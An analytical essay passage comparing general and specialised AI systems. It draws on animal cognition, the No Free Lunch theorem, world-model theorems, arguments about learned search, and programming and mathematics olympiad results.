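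The comparisons between species have serious weaknesses, though. Most combine results from different laboratories or count published reports of clever behaviour. Ludwig Huber objects that such counts can mislead. New Caledonian crows are famous for using tools, but experiments haven't shown them to be clearly cleverer than carrion crows, which don't use tools. When researchers test individuals of several species in the same experiments, the general factor tends to disappear. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) tested 99 animals from seven primate species this way and found no evidence of the factor. Burkart and colleagues blame small samples and noise. They may be right, but their conclusion then rests on the less controlled studies. The factor may also not be the same thing in different animals. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) mentions a proposal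 that animals rely more on learning simple associations and people more on working out rules.

### A mind made of modules

The main alternative to the theory of general intelligence is that a mind is a collection of modules, each of which evolved to solve one recurring problem. Modules work quickly and without effort, but some are very inflexible. A digging wasp that is interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to start the whole routine again. Some evolutionary psychologists think human minds consist entirely of modules, including ones for recognising faces and detecting cheats. But many of them use "module" loosely enough to include learning systems and central control, which makes their theory compatible with general intelligence.

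It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a skill is a module. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which evolved, from secondary ones, which an animal learns slowly and then performs automatically. For example, a mathematician's skill at solving equations can't have evolved, though it can be as fast and effortless as an instinct. Burkart and colleagues conclude that human and animal minds are mixtures of both, in proportions that vary between species.

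They also consider general intelligence an evolutionary puzzle, which is a problem for anyone who uses evolution to support the route claim. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy, a large brain slows growth, and an animal with general ability still has to learn what it needs before it starves or is eaten. On their account, the earliest vertebrates probably had only modules, and general ability came later, in lineages that could meet these demands. Even in those lineages, it may not be an advantage. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of a wild bird, found that better general performance was associated with less success in raising young to fledging.

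The advantages of general ability could outweigh its disadvantages when the environment changes. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) reports an argument that selection can build a module only if the same problem keeps coming back. A bird species can evolve a good memory for stored food over many hard winters, but it can't evolve a module for a problem it has never met. Among birds, mammals and several other groups, species with larger brains tend to be better at colonising new places. This is the best support for the route claim from animal studies, but it applies only where obstacles are unpredictable; in stable environments, evolution mostly produced specialists.

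Burkart and colleagues think social learning also made a difference, because an animal that can copy its elders learns more useful skills with the same brain. Humans take this furthest. In one set of tests, two-year-old children did no better than chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but they did much better on social ones. If the human advantage starts with these social skills, then some of what looks like general ability in one person is an ability to learn from others. Mathematics and engineering took many people thousands of years to develop, and no one starting from scratch could have produced them.

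### From one species to engineered systems

Humans show that general ability is possible, and that it can arise in response to demands that don't include the tasks it later proves useful for. The human case is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Only one living species does mathematics, and it is also the species asking how often general ability arises, so our having it is no evidence that it was likely to arise.

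Evolution also had constraints that developers don't have. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and manage its relationships with one brain. It can't hand one of these jobs to another animal that evolved only to do that. Developers can build a separate system for each job, such as a program that only plays chess. They can also copy a finished system as often as they like, whereas every child has to learn arithmetic from scratch. Both differences make specialists more practical for developers than they were for our ancestors. On the other hand, developers can use far more energy than a body can supply, so the energy demands that kept most animals' brains small are less of an obstacle to them.

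The choice of training tasks probably matters most. Another commentary on the review describes computer programs that breed artificial agents by a process modelled on natural selection. Most had produced agents with only a few skills, since nothing rewarded having more. In 2016, Stanton and Clune bred agents that learned as many skills as possible by rewarding each one for the number of different things it did and for trying things that were new to it. So selection by itself doesn't lead to general ability. The human case is a reasonable guide to what may happen when developers train a single system on many changing tasks, but a poor one when they train it on a single task.

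## What does theory say about generalists and specialists?

Examples from evolution can't settle whether general or specialised AI is the better design, but some mathematical results are more directly relevant. Critics of general AI most often cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

### No Free Lunch

The theorem is about methods of searching for good solutions. There is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and a problem $f$ gives each candidate a score. A search method tries a candidate, sees its score, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose another candidate it hasn't tried. After $m$ tries it has a list $s$ of $m$ scores. Only this list counts towards its performance, so computing time is free. For any two methods $a$ and $b$, any $m$ and any list $s$,

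$$\sum_f P(s\mid f,m,a)=\sum_f P(s\mid f,m,b),$$

where the sums run over every possible problem. If the methods involve no chance, each probability is 0 or 1, and each sum just counts the problems on which a method produces that list. So however one scores the lists, any two methods do equally well on average over all problems. Climbing uphill is no better a way to find a summit than walking downhill, and neither beats picking points at random.

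The smallest interesting case has two candidates, A and B, and two scores, 0 and 1. That makes four possible problems. The aim is to find a candidate that scores 1.

| Problem | Score of A | Score of B | Tries needed, A first | Tries needed, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method succeeds on the first try on two problems, on the second try on one, and never on the remaining one. Learning from the first try doesn't help. If A scores 1, the problem must be 10 or 11, and B scores 0 on 10 and 1 on 11. The proof for larger sets also relies on the fact that, whatever the earlier scores, the next candidate gets each possible score in equally many of the problems consistent with them.

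Search in such a world is close to hopeless. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a formula for the average number of tries needed to find a solution. With a million candidates and a single solution, every method needs about 500,000 tries on average.

The theorem rules out a method that is best on every conceivable problem, because all methods have the same average performance across those problems. For the same reason, it gives specialists no overall advantage. A specialist can do better only on problems with structure that suits it, and a broad method might suit structured problems too.

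Suppose that problem 10 never occurs and the other three are equally likely. Trying B first then succeeds immediately on two problems out of three, while trying A first does so on only one. According to Igel and Toussaint, when all the problems in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives a problem in the set. The set in this example fails the condition because swapping the scores in 01 gives 10, which is missing. By their formula, 7 of the 15 non-empty sets of two-candidate problems meet the condition, but with four candidates only 31 of 65,535 do.

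Most practical problems also fail the condition. On a map of real terrain, for example, neighbouring points have similar heights, so the ground never drops from the highest peak to the lowest valley between one point and the next. Shuffling the heights would put some peaks next to valleys, and the map would not resemble any real place.

### Which structure does the world have?

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that averaging over all problems equally was a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. But he insists that knowing the world has some structure isn't enough to choose a method, because the method has to fit that particular structure. For example, if 01 had been the missing problem instead of 10, it would have been better to try A first.

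Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that compressibility is a plausible candidate for this structure. They use the same $K$ as Legg and Hutter's formula, the length of the shortest program that produces something. At most about one random string of bits in a million has a program even 21 bits shorter than the string itself, whereas real data compress well. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, including patterns they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues reshaped tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and found that networks designed for computer vision generalised well on them, even though the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, favoured simple sequences of numbers over complicated ones, and its larger versions did so more strongly.

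Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems. They add that the field's history fits this, since researchers now mostly use the same kind of network for tasks that used to need their own algorithms.

Wolpert had already rejected earlier arguments from compressibility because they assume a particular distribution of problems and then derive an advantage from it. He is right that nobody can prove such an assumption without making others. But specialists depend on the same kind of assumption, such as that new proteins will resemble known ones, and so does ordinary scientific practice. Researchers usually test several methods on held-out data and keep the one that does best. Wolpert shows that over all possible problems, keeping the worst one would work just as well. Nobody takes this as a reason to keep the worst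 method, so it is hard to see why the theorem should count against general AI in particular.

### Many tasks on one budget

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of general intelligence that cover anything computable, and it works well against those definitions. The route claim is much more modest, since it concerns obstacles in the actual world. Against claims this modest, Goldfeder and colleagues rely more on the limits of resources. A system that uses a finite amount of energy on a few tasks will do them better than one that spreads the same energy over many. If the number of tasks is infinite, each task's share falls to zero.

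The argument from limited resources is correct, but it compares a system that does a few things with a system that does many on the same budget. Anyone who needs to handle a hundred kinds of task must divide the budget among them, whether they use separate specialists or a single system. Suppose there are 100 tasks and 100 units of training. Each specialist gets 1 unit. If the tasks have nothing in common, a single system also has 1 unit for each task, so the two approaches tie. Now suppose that half of what each task requires is the same for all of them. Each specialist must use 0.5 units to learn the common half and 0.5 to learn the rest. The single system can use 50 units to learn the common half once and still have 0.5 for the rest of each task. Limited resources are therefore a good reason to attempt fewer tasks, but they are a reason to prefer a hundred specialists only if the tasks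 share very little or if learning them together does harm.

Goldfeder and colleagues think training on several tasks often does harm. They accept that it can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but say it can also cause negative transfer, where training on some tasks worsens performance on another. They say this may happen because the tasks compete for limited space in the network or pull its settings in opposite directions.

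The smallest possible network shows how this happens. Let it have a single adjustable number, $w$, which is also its output. One task calls for an output of 1 and the other for −1, and the penalty is the square of the error. Training on both tasks minimises

$$(w-1)^2+(w+1)^2,$$

which gives $w=0$ and a penalty of 1 on each task. Two separate networks would each have a penalty of 0. But if the network has a second number, $v$, which it adds only when the input indicates the second task, then $w=1$ and $v=-2$ bring both penalties to 0. In this example, negative transfer comes from having too little capacity and no way to tell the tasks apart, and a slightly larger network solves both problems.

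Some large models use a version of this remedy, sending each query to a subset of their parameters so that different parts can specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an acknowledgement that specialisation wins. They allow that a system which folds both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist, but only if it recovers specialisation internally. They thereby concede most of what the route claim requires, because a system can have general ability even if its parts each do something different.

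Their argument from planning is weaker. They argue that much of what people mean by being able to do anything is planning, and that planning problems can quickly become intractable. With 10 options at each step, there are $10^{30}$ possible 30-step plans. A specialised agent can avoid the worst of this because it deals only with certain environments and goals, whose structure it can exploit. But the intractability results concern the worst case, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that planning is possible in practice. The worst cases would defeat a team of specialists too. A general system can also exploit structure once it recognises what kind of problem it has, so the comparison depends on how reliably it can do that.

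Goldfeder and colleagues have a better reply to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which use more and more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. They agree with Sutton, and expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold. But they expect the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. Knowing a lot about a task and concentrating on it are separate advantages, and Sutton's lesson is about the first. Tests can show whether concentrating on one task still helps, and AlphaFold is the usual example.

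The system Goldfeder and colleagues propose still has to adapt to any useful task. They expect it to pick up generic knowledge from unlabelled data and to use a model of the world to plan and take on new tasks. They mainly reject the idea of a system that can already do everything. They do want general learning, which is what Barnett and Gillen's argument about long projects requires.

### Agents and world models

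"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to programs that generate video. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use it in a precise sense: a world model gives, approximately, the probability $P$ that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned one. Their assumptions are these:

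- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either at once, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
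- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

It follows that the agent's choices alone are enough to work out an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent gives an error of at most about 0.07 if it can manage goals with 101 subgoals, and at most about 0.007 if it can manage 10,001. Handling longer goals can make up for poor reliability, so an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best, but on goals with 1,001 subgoals, also gives an error of at most about 0.07. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the error for the agent that manages 101 subgoals could be nearly five times the probability itself,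 so a competent agent may know very little about rare events.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it chooses. For example, a button might sometimes release a ball. The agent can pull a red lever and then try to get more than $k$ balls from 100 presses, or pull a blue lever and try to get $k$ or fewer. A competent agent pulls the red lever when $k$ is very low and the blue lever when $k$ is very high. An observer can repeat the offer with different values of $k$ to find where the agent switches. If it switches at around 30, the chance of a ball is around 30% per press. A competent agent's choices contain this information, so the observer doesn't have to look inside the agent or assume that it calculates probabilities.

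Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They construct one whose behaviour is optimal whatever the relevant probability is. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, and the same action is often best across a wide range of probabilities. It would need to know more only if its goals took several steps.

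They also tested the method on agents that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee no longer applied. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe their whole environment and act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

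This theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at many goals and concludes that the agent has a world model. It doesn't prove the route claim that hard tasks require general ability, because hard tasks aren't among its assumptions. The theorem also applies to tiny environments. An agent that could steer a game of chess into any position on request would satisfy it with a model of chess and no knowledge of steel suppliers.

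The proof does support the route claim a little, because the agent has to be good at only about $n$ simple goals, not at every goal up to depth $n$. So training on a modest number of tasks could force a system to learn how its whole environment works, and that knowledge would in principle be enough to work out how to achieve any other goal there. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain why AI systems acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. But the theorem shows only that the information is present, and a system might not use it to plan.

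The theorem is also useful to critics, because it implies that training an agent to succeed at many long-term goals in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent has to learn as it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds. Coping with a changed environment requires even more knowledge. If two things always occur together, an agent may not need to know which causes which to pursue a new goal. But it does need to know once something breaks the link between them, and many unforeseen obstacles break such links.

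### Is one search procedure shorter than many rules?

A different argument begins with how training works and comes closer to what the route claim needs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues make it in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), as part of a discussion of when a trained system will become an optimizer. By this they mean a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on some objective. The argument goes like this:

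1. Some tasks call for very complex behaviour.
2. Training tends to favour simpler algorithms over more complex ones that do equally well.
3. So, on those tasks, training favours a compressed way of producing the complex behaviour.
4. One way to compress it is to use general features of the task instead of memorising the right output for each input, and a search procedure does this.
5. So training on complex tasks will tend to produce systems that search.

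A maze illustrates step 4. A maze with 100 squares has 9,900 pairs of different starting and finishing squares. A complete list of rules would need a first move for every pair, and a different maze would need a new list. A program that searches outwards from the start until it reaches the finish takes perhaps a dozen lines and works in any maze. The search is slower to run, though, because it may have to visit all 100 squares, whereas looking up a move takes one step.

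Whether training prefers it therefore depends on what "simpler" means. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about this and about how training is supposed to select for it. He attributes to Hubinger a version that measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm a network carries out. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* shows how much the choice of definition matters by contrasting a preference for short programs with a preference for fast ones. Many short programs are very powerful optimizers, but they get their power by using enormous amounts of computation.

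*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an online essay, quotes the argument and rejects its conclusion, mainly on the grounds that *inner search processes are not compute efficient*. A network has limited computation for each output, so shortcuts that save computation can be more useful than a shorter program. The saving in length may also be smaller than it looks, because every layer in a simple network runs once, so a loop of ten rounds has to be written into the weights ten times. According to the essay, search is likely mainly where there are few regularities to exploit, as in mazes that change every time. Elsewhere, training could still produce goal-directed behaviour without search, just as a thermostat keeps a room near the right temperature by comparing two numbers.

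Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory and deliberately left out concrete examples. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks, with mixed results. Several teams have found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Others have found signs that chess networks look ahead. But networks that do arithmetic can rely on a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method, which is some evidence against the simplicity argument. The method of addition that children learn at school is very short, so if training reliably found the shortest program, one would expect it to find a general method for arithmetic.

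A network can also use both search and heuristics. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess-playing network that uses look-ahead in its computation, but competing heuristics can still override the look-ahead in the final output. So finding either search or heuristics inside a system isn't enough to predict what it will do.

Most of this evidence fits the objection about computation. Researchers have found signs of planning in chess and Sokoban, where players do badly if they don't look ahead. But a Sokoban network that plans ten pushes ahead is still a specialist. Search makes a system such as Stockfish flexible within whatever its model covers, and breadth has to come from a model that covers many domains. The simplicity argument could also explain why a system would have such a model, if one search procedure and one broad model are shorter than a separate pair for every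 domain. How much shorter they are depends on how much the domains have in common. The argument about budgets and the reply to No Free Lunch also depend on this.

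## Do general AI systems beat specialised ones on hard tasks?

We can't work out from theory how much different domains have in common, but we can run general and specialised systems on the same problems and compare their scores. Most of these comparisons come from programming and mathematics contests, which ought to favour specialists because the problems in each contest come from one field and have definite answers. If general systems win even there, Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation is somewhat weaker.

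Few of today's systems are purely general or purely specialised. Developers built AlphaFold only to predict the shapes of proteins, but they now more often start with a general model and specialise it by training it further on a task or writing a scaffold for it. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets school students six programming problems, each worth up to 100 points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and hidden tests determine how many points each program earns. In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, entered a system called o1-ioi that it had specialised for the contest. Its researchers describe the system in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They started with o1, a general model that reasons at length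 before answering, and trained it further on hard programming problems. Then they wrote a strategy for the contest by hand:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run the programs on them, and group together programs that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups by a learned score and by how their programs do on the tests, using weights tuned on earlier years' contests.
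4. Submit the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask, until the 50 submissions run out.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the human contestants. Choosing 50 programs at random instead of using the ranking would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-made contest strategy. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had done the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had also developed part of that strategy by itself. For some problems, it wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then used it to check the answers of a faster one.

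OpenAI also estimated how the systems would rate on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests.

| System | What OpenAI changed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | General model | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi | More training on programming | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | Rejected programs that failed the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | Added grouping and ranking | 2,214 |
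| o3 | More training, no hand-made strategy | 2,724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and o3 then scored 510 points higher still. On this scale, a 510-point lead means the stronger contestant should finish ahead about 95% of the time. Critics of general AI can point to the first gain, because both systems were built on the same model. The second gain is less informative, because o3 was a later model trained with far more computing power, but it does show that a new general model can overtake a specialised version of an old one.

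General models have kept improving since then. At the 2025 world finals for university teams, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental model solved the remaining one. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at AtCoder, a contest for the world's best competitive programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and a small scaffold that let it spend more computation on each problem. OpenAI says it did not train its recent systems for particular contests, unlike o1-ioi. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*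 (2026) reports that OpenAI's system also won AtCoder's other division, which asks for the best solution one can find to an open-ended problem, even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to suit humans.

The best recent results for specialised systems come from the chip maker NVIDIA. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting 22,000 contest problems, having a strong general model write worked solutions, and training weaker models on them. This training raised the score of NVIDIA's small model, Nano, from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points on the 2025 olympiad, with one attempt at each problem. NVIDIA's much larger general model, Ultra, which uses about eighteen times as many parameters at each step, scored 45.5% before any such training. On two other sets of contest problems,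 the specialised Nano scored slightly below Ultra. Narrow training therefore made a small model roughly as good at coding contests as a much bigger general one, and the small model would cost far less to run.

NVIDIA then specialised Ultra as well and ran it live on the problems of the 2026 olympiad. It had the same time limits as the students, 50 submissions per problem and no internet. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The result is unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise the run. NVIDIA had changed its usual procedure for the contest, for example by generating 1,000 programs per problem in the last round instead of 200. The usual procedure averaged 521.72 in five later runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the changes may not have helped much.

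General models did even better on the same problems. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* that two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored a perfect 600, each in a scaffold that the team wrote for olympiads. Codeforces graded the answers against hidden tests. This was not a controlled comparison, since NVIDIA had one live attempt under contest rules. But a general model also did better in NVIDIA's own tests. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% on the 2025 problems with single attempts, while the specialised Ultra scored 59.4% after training on GLM-5.2's worked solutions.

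### Olympiad mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. It built on an earlier system in which a language model suggested steps and a program worked out their consequences. Together, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems and finished one point short of gold. HotNews' *Premieră* (2026) reports that they took two to three days.

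A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The general models publicly available at the time scored below 40% in tests by *MathArena* (2025). But the gap may have been smaller than it looked. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, general models released by that March already had much of what they needed to solve olympiad problems, and minor improvements were probably enough for them to use it.

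In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI models had achieved the perfect score of 42 in the mathematics olympiad, which only seven of the 666 students did. Several other companies' models also reportedly scored 42, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that an investor tested those and used AI agents to grade them, whereas the olympiad's organisers graded the two Chinese entries. Even the official scores provide little evidence about whether general systems beat specialised ones. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that neither company released enough detail for outsiders to compare model sizes, computing power or numbers of attempts.

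NVIDIA's mathematics team was much more open. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) made two specialised versions of Ultra. They trained one on proofs and corrections written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model, and trained the other by rewarding it for good proofs. Their scaffold generated 384 attempts at each problem. It accepted a proof only if it passed all sixteen separate checks for correctness, and otherwise it revised the best attempts and tried again. They kept the unspecialised Ultra as a third source of proofs, because in their experiments a second model could solve problems the first couldn't, whereas doubling one model's attempts added little. The official graders gave the system 30 points, one more than gold required.

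In a test by Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, several general models matched or beat that score. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* lists 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 for Claude Fable 5 and 35 for Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 30, the same as the NVIDIA system that had learned from it. These are unofficial best scores, and there is reason to treat them with caution. During NVIDIA's run, its AI graders put the total at about 32, and an independent panel of AI models agreed. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the human graders gave one point each.

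The results of Zhang and colleagues are the best evidence for general models on this contest, because a persuasive but faulty proof would have scored nothing. They required every proof to be in Lean and had a computer check it against a trusted version of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both solved all six problems using the team's scaffold.

| System on the 2026 IMO | Specialised for mathematics? | Result | Graded by |
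|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's models | Unclear | 42 points each | Olympiad graders |
| NVIDIA's system | Further training and a scaffold | 30 points | Olympiad graders |
| GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Scaffold only | 6 of 6 problems | Proof checker |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by Cline | No | 42 points | Unofficial |
| GLM-5.2, tested by Cline | No | 21 points | Unofficial |

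Specialised systems fare better against general ones on undergraduate mathematics. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from a North American university competition, written in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them in Zhang and colleagues' scaffold, and so did a system from Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. The benchmark therefore can't show which of the two is better. Seed-Prover 1.5, a system for writing Lean proofs, solved 581.

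Research results are even harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues mention a recent OpenAI system that produced a resolution, written in Lean, of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They add that OpenAI has not released both the model and the full procedure behind it. Without both, outsiders can't judge how far OpenAI specialised the system for mathematics, so it isn't clear whether the result favours general or specialised systems.

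### How much does the scaffold do?

A win by GPT-5.6 Sol in a scaffold made for olympiads is partly a win for specialisation. Zhang and colleagues' scaffold splits the work among several sessions of the same model. One session, the worker, writes a solution. Another reviews it without seeing the worker's reasoning and sends back a list of faults. For mathematics and chemistry, the worker can also consult a collection of notes, such as results from proofs the system has already completed. A Lean proof must also pass the computer check, which catches any attempt to prove an easier statement than the one in the problem.

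GPT-5.6's official score on Lean-Eval, a set of 304 research-level problems, was 112. In this scaffold it solved 251. More than doubling the score without changing the model itself is a large effect, though the scaffold may also have used more computation, which could account for some of the gain.

On easier problems, the gain from a scaffold shrinks as models improve. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five general models on the 2026 IMO problems, first in each provider's own coding agent and then in AutoFyn, a scaffold for long tasks. GLM-5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 had already solved every problem, so AutoFyn could not raise its score. However, the Lean-Eval result suggests that scaffolds remain useful as models improve.

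Scaffolds can also be the only specialised part of a successful system. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reached gold on the 2025 programming olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The method generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, and chooses which to submit. OpenAI wrote a similar strategy for o1-ioi and then dropped it for o3. A contest strategy may therefore be worth writing for a weaker model even if a stronger one does well without it.

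### Proteins, chess and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or longer. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Google DeepMind trained it on shapes that laboratories had measured over about half a century and placed in a public database. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related ones in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind designed the network to use such clues.

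Goldfeder and colleagues credit AlphaFold's "dramatic gains" to training and design choices made for this one task. They are probably right, but the version they cite dates from 2021, and its main rivals were other specialised methods. Its success shows how much a team can achieve by concentrating on one problem with good data, but not how a general model would do with the same data and similar effort.

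Weather forecasting is another field where specialised systems have beaten other specialised systems. Traditional forecasts simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. GraphCast, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, instead learned from about 40 years of reconstructed weather data. It predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier, then repeats the step to forecast further ahead. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on most measures, and much faster to run. Like AlphaFold, it is evidence that narrow systems can be excellent, but not that general ones would be worse.

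In chess, the specialised program has a clear practical advantage. Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, far more than a language model can by writing out its reasoning. AlphaZero, which beat the Stockfish of the time, also played chess with a specialised network. DeepMind used one general learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game. Stockfish's developers later gave it a small neural network for judging positions and kept its fast search.

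A general model can use the specialised systems in these fields instead of competing with them. A chatbot with access to a computer can run Stockfish and report its move. The user gets Stockfish's strength, and the general model only has to recognise a chess question and pass on the position correctly. In programming contests, general models build the specialised system themselves, because the answer to each problem is a program that does one narrow job, often far faster than the model could do it by reasoning. A general model that can write or run such programs has little need to be good at every narrow task. But it can't use a specialised system that nobody has built, and it can't easily build its own equivalent of AlphaFold during a conversation.

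### Armstrong's argument from narrow successes

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the researcher Stuart Armstrong noted that people in the field had thought in terms of general intelligence since the 1950s, yet nearly all the progress had been narrow. Programs had mastered chess without anything like understanding, one had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cars could drive themselves but do little else. He thought this record should lower our confidence that general intelligence is feasible. He also doubted that building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is a good way to achieve a goal in one domain. A generalist might turn out to be "pitifully inadequate" beside a specialist.

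Armstrong illustrated the worry with three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored up to 100. He took a system's power to be the product of its scores and supposed that these three systems take equal effort to build:

$$10\times10\times10=1000,\qquad 20\times20\times5=2000,\qquad 100\times5\times5=2500.$$

The most specialised system is the most powerful, even though a low score in any area reduces the product. He added that specialists might be hard to combine. If joining a social expert to a spatial one gave scores of only 21, 21 and 5, the combined system would have a power of 2,205, less than the social expert alone. He concluded that the most dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

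He meant his numbers only to show that this could happen, and a modest change reverses the result. If the same effort produced a general system with scores of 14 instead of 10, its power would be 2,744, and it would win. The result therefore depends on how much general ability a given effort produces, and in 2014 nobody had much evidence about that.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people took up chemical engineering and programming before evolution could produce specialists in them. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot. Another commenter argued that, whichever view is right, an AI that is good only at designing weapons or viruses could be dangerous enough to worry about.

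Armstrong's examples were accurate, and specialists still lead in chess. But the claim that there had been little progress on general systems is now badly out of date, and the fear that a generalist would be pitifully inadequate has proved wrong in programming and mathematics. The general systems that proved him wrong are also good at much more than contests. Armstrong had never ruled this out. He remained convinced that general intelligence was possible and that it deserved the most worry. It was wrong to infer from a run of narrow successes that later ones would also be narrow, and anyone who now predicts general successes everywhere because of the last two years would be making a similar inference.

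### What the two groups of tasks have in common

Three factors could explain why general models do so well in contests while specialised systems have led elsewhere: the data, how easily someone can check an answer, and how much the problems vary.

| Task | Main data | Checking an answer | What changes between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Text and code | Run the program | The method needed |
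| Olympiad proofs | Text and formal proofs | Proof checker or human graders | The method needed |
| Chess | Games, including self-play | Play to the end | The position |
| Protein shapes | Sequences and measured shapes | Laboratory measurement | The protein |
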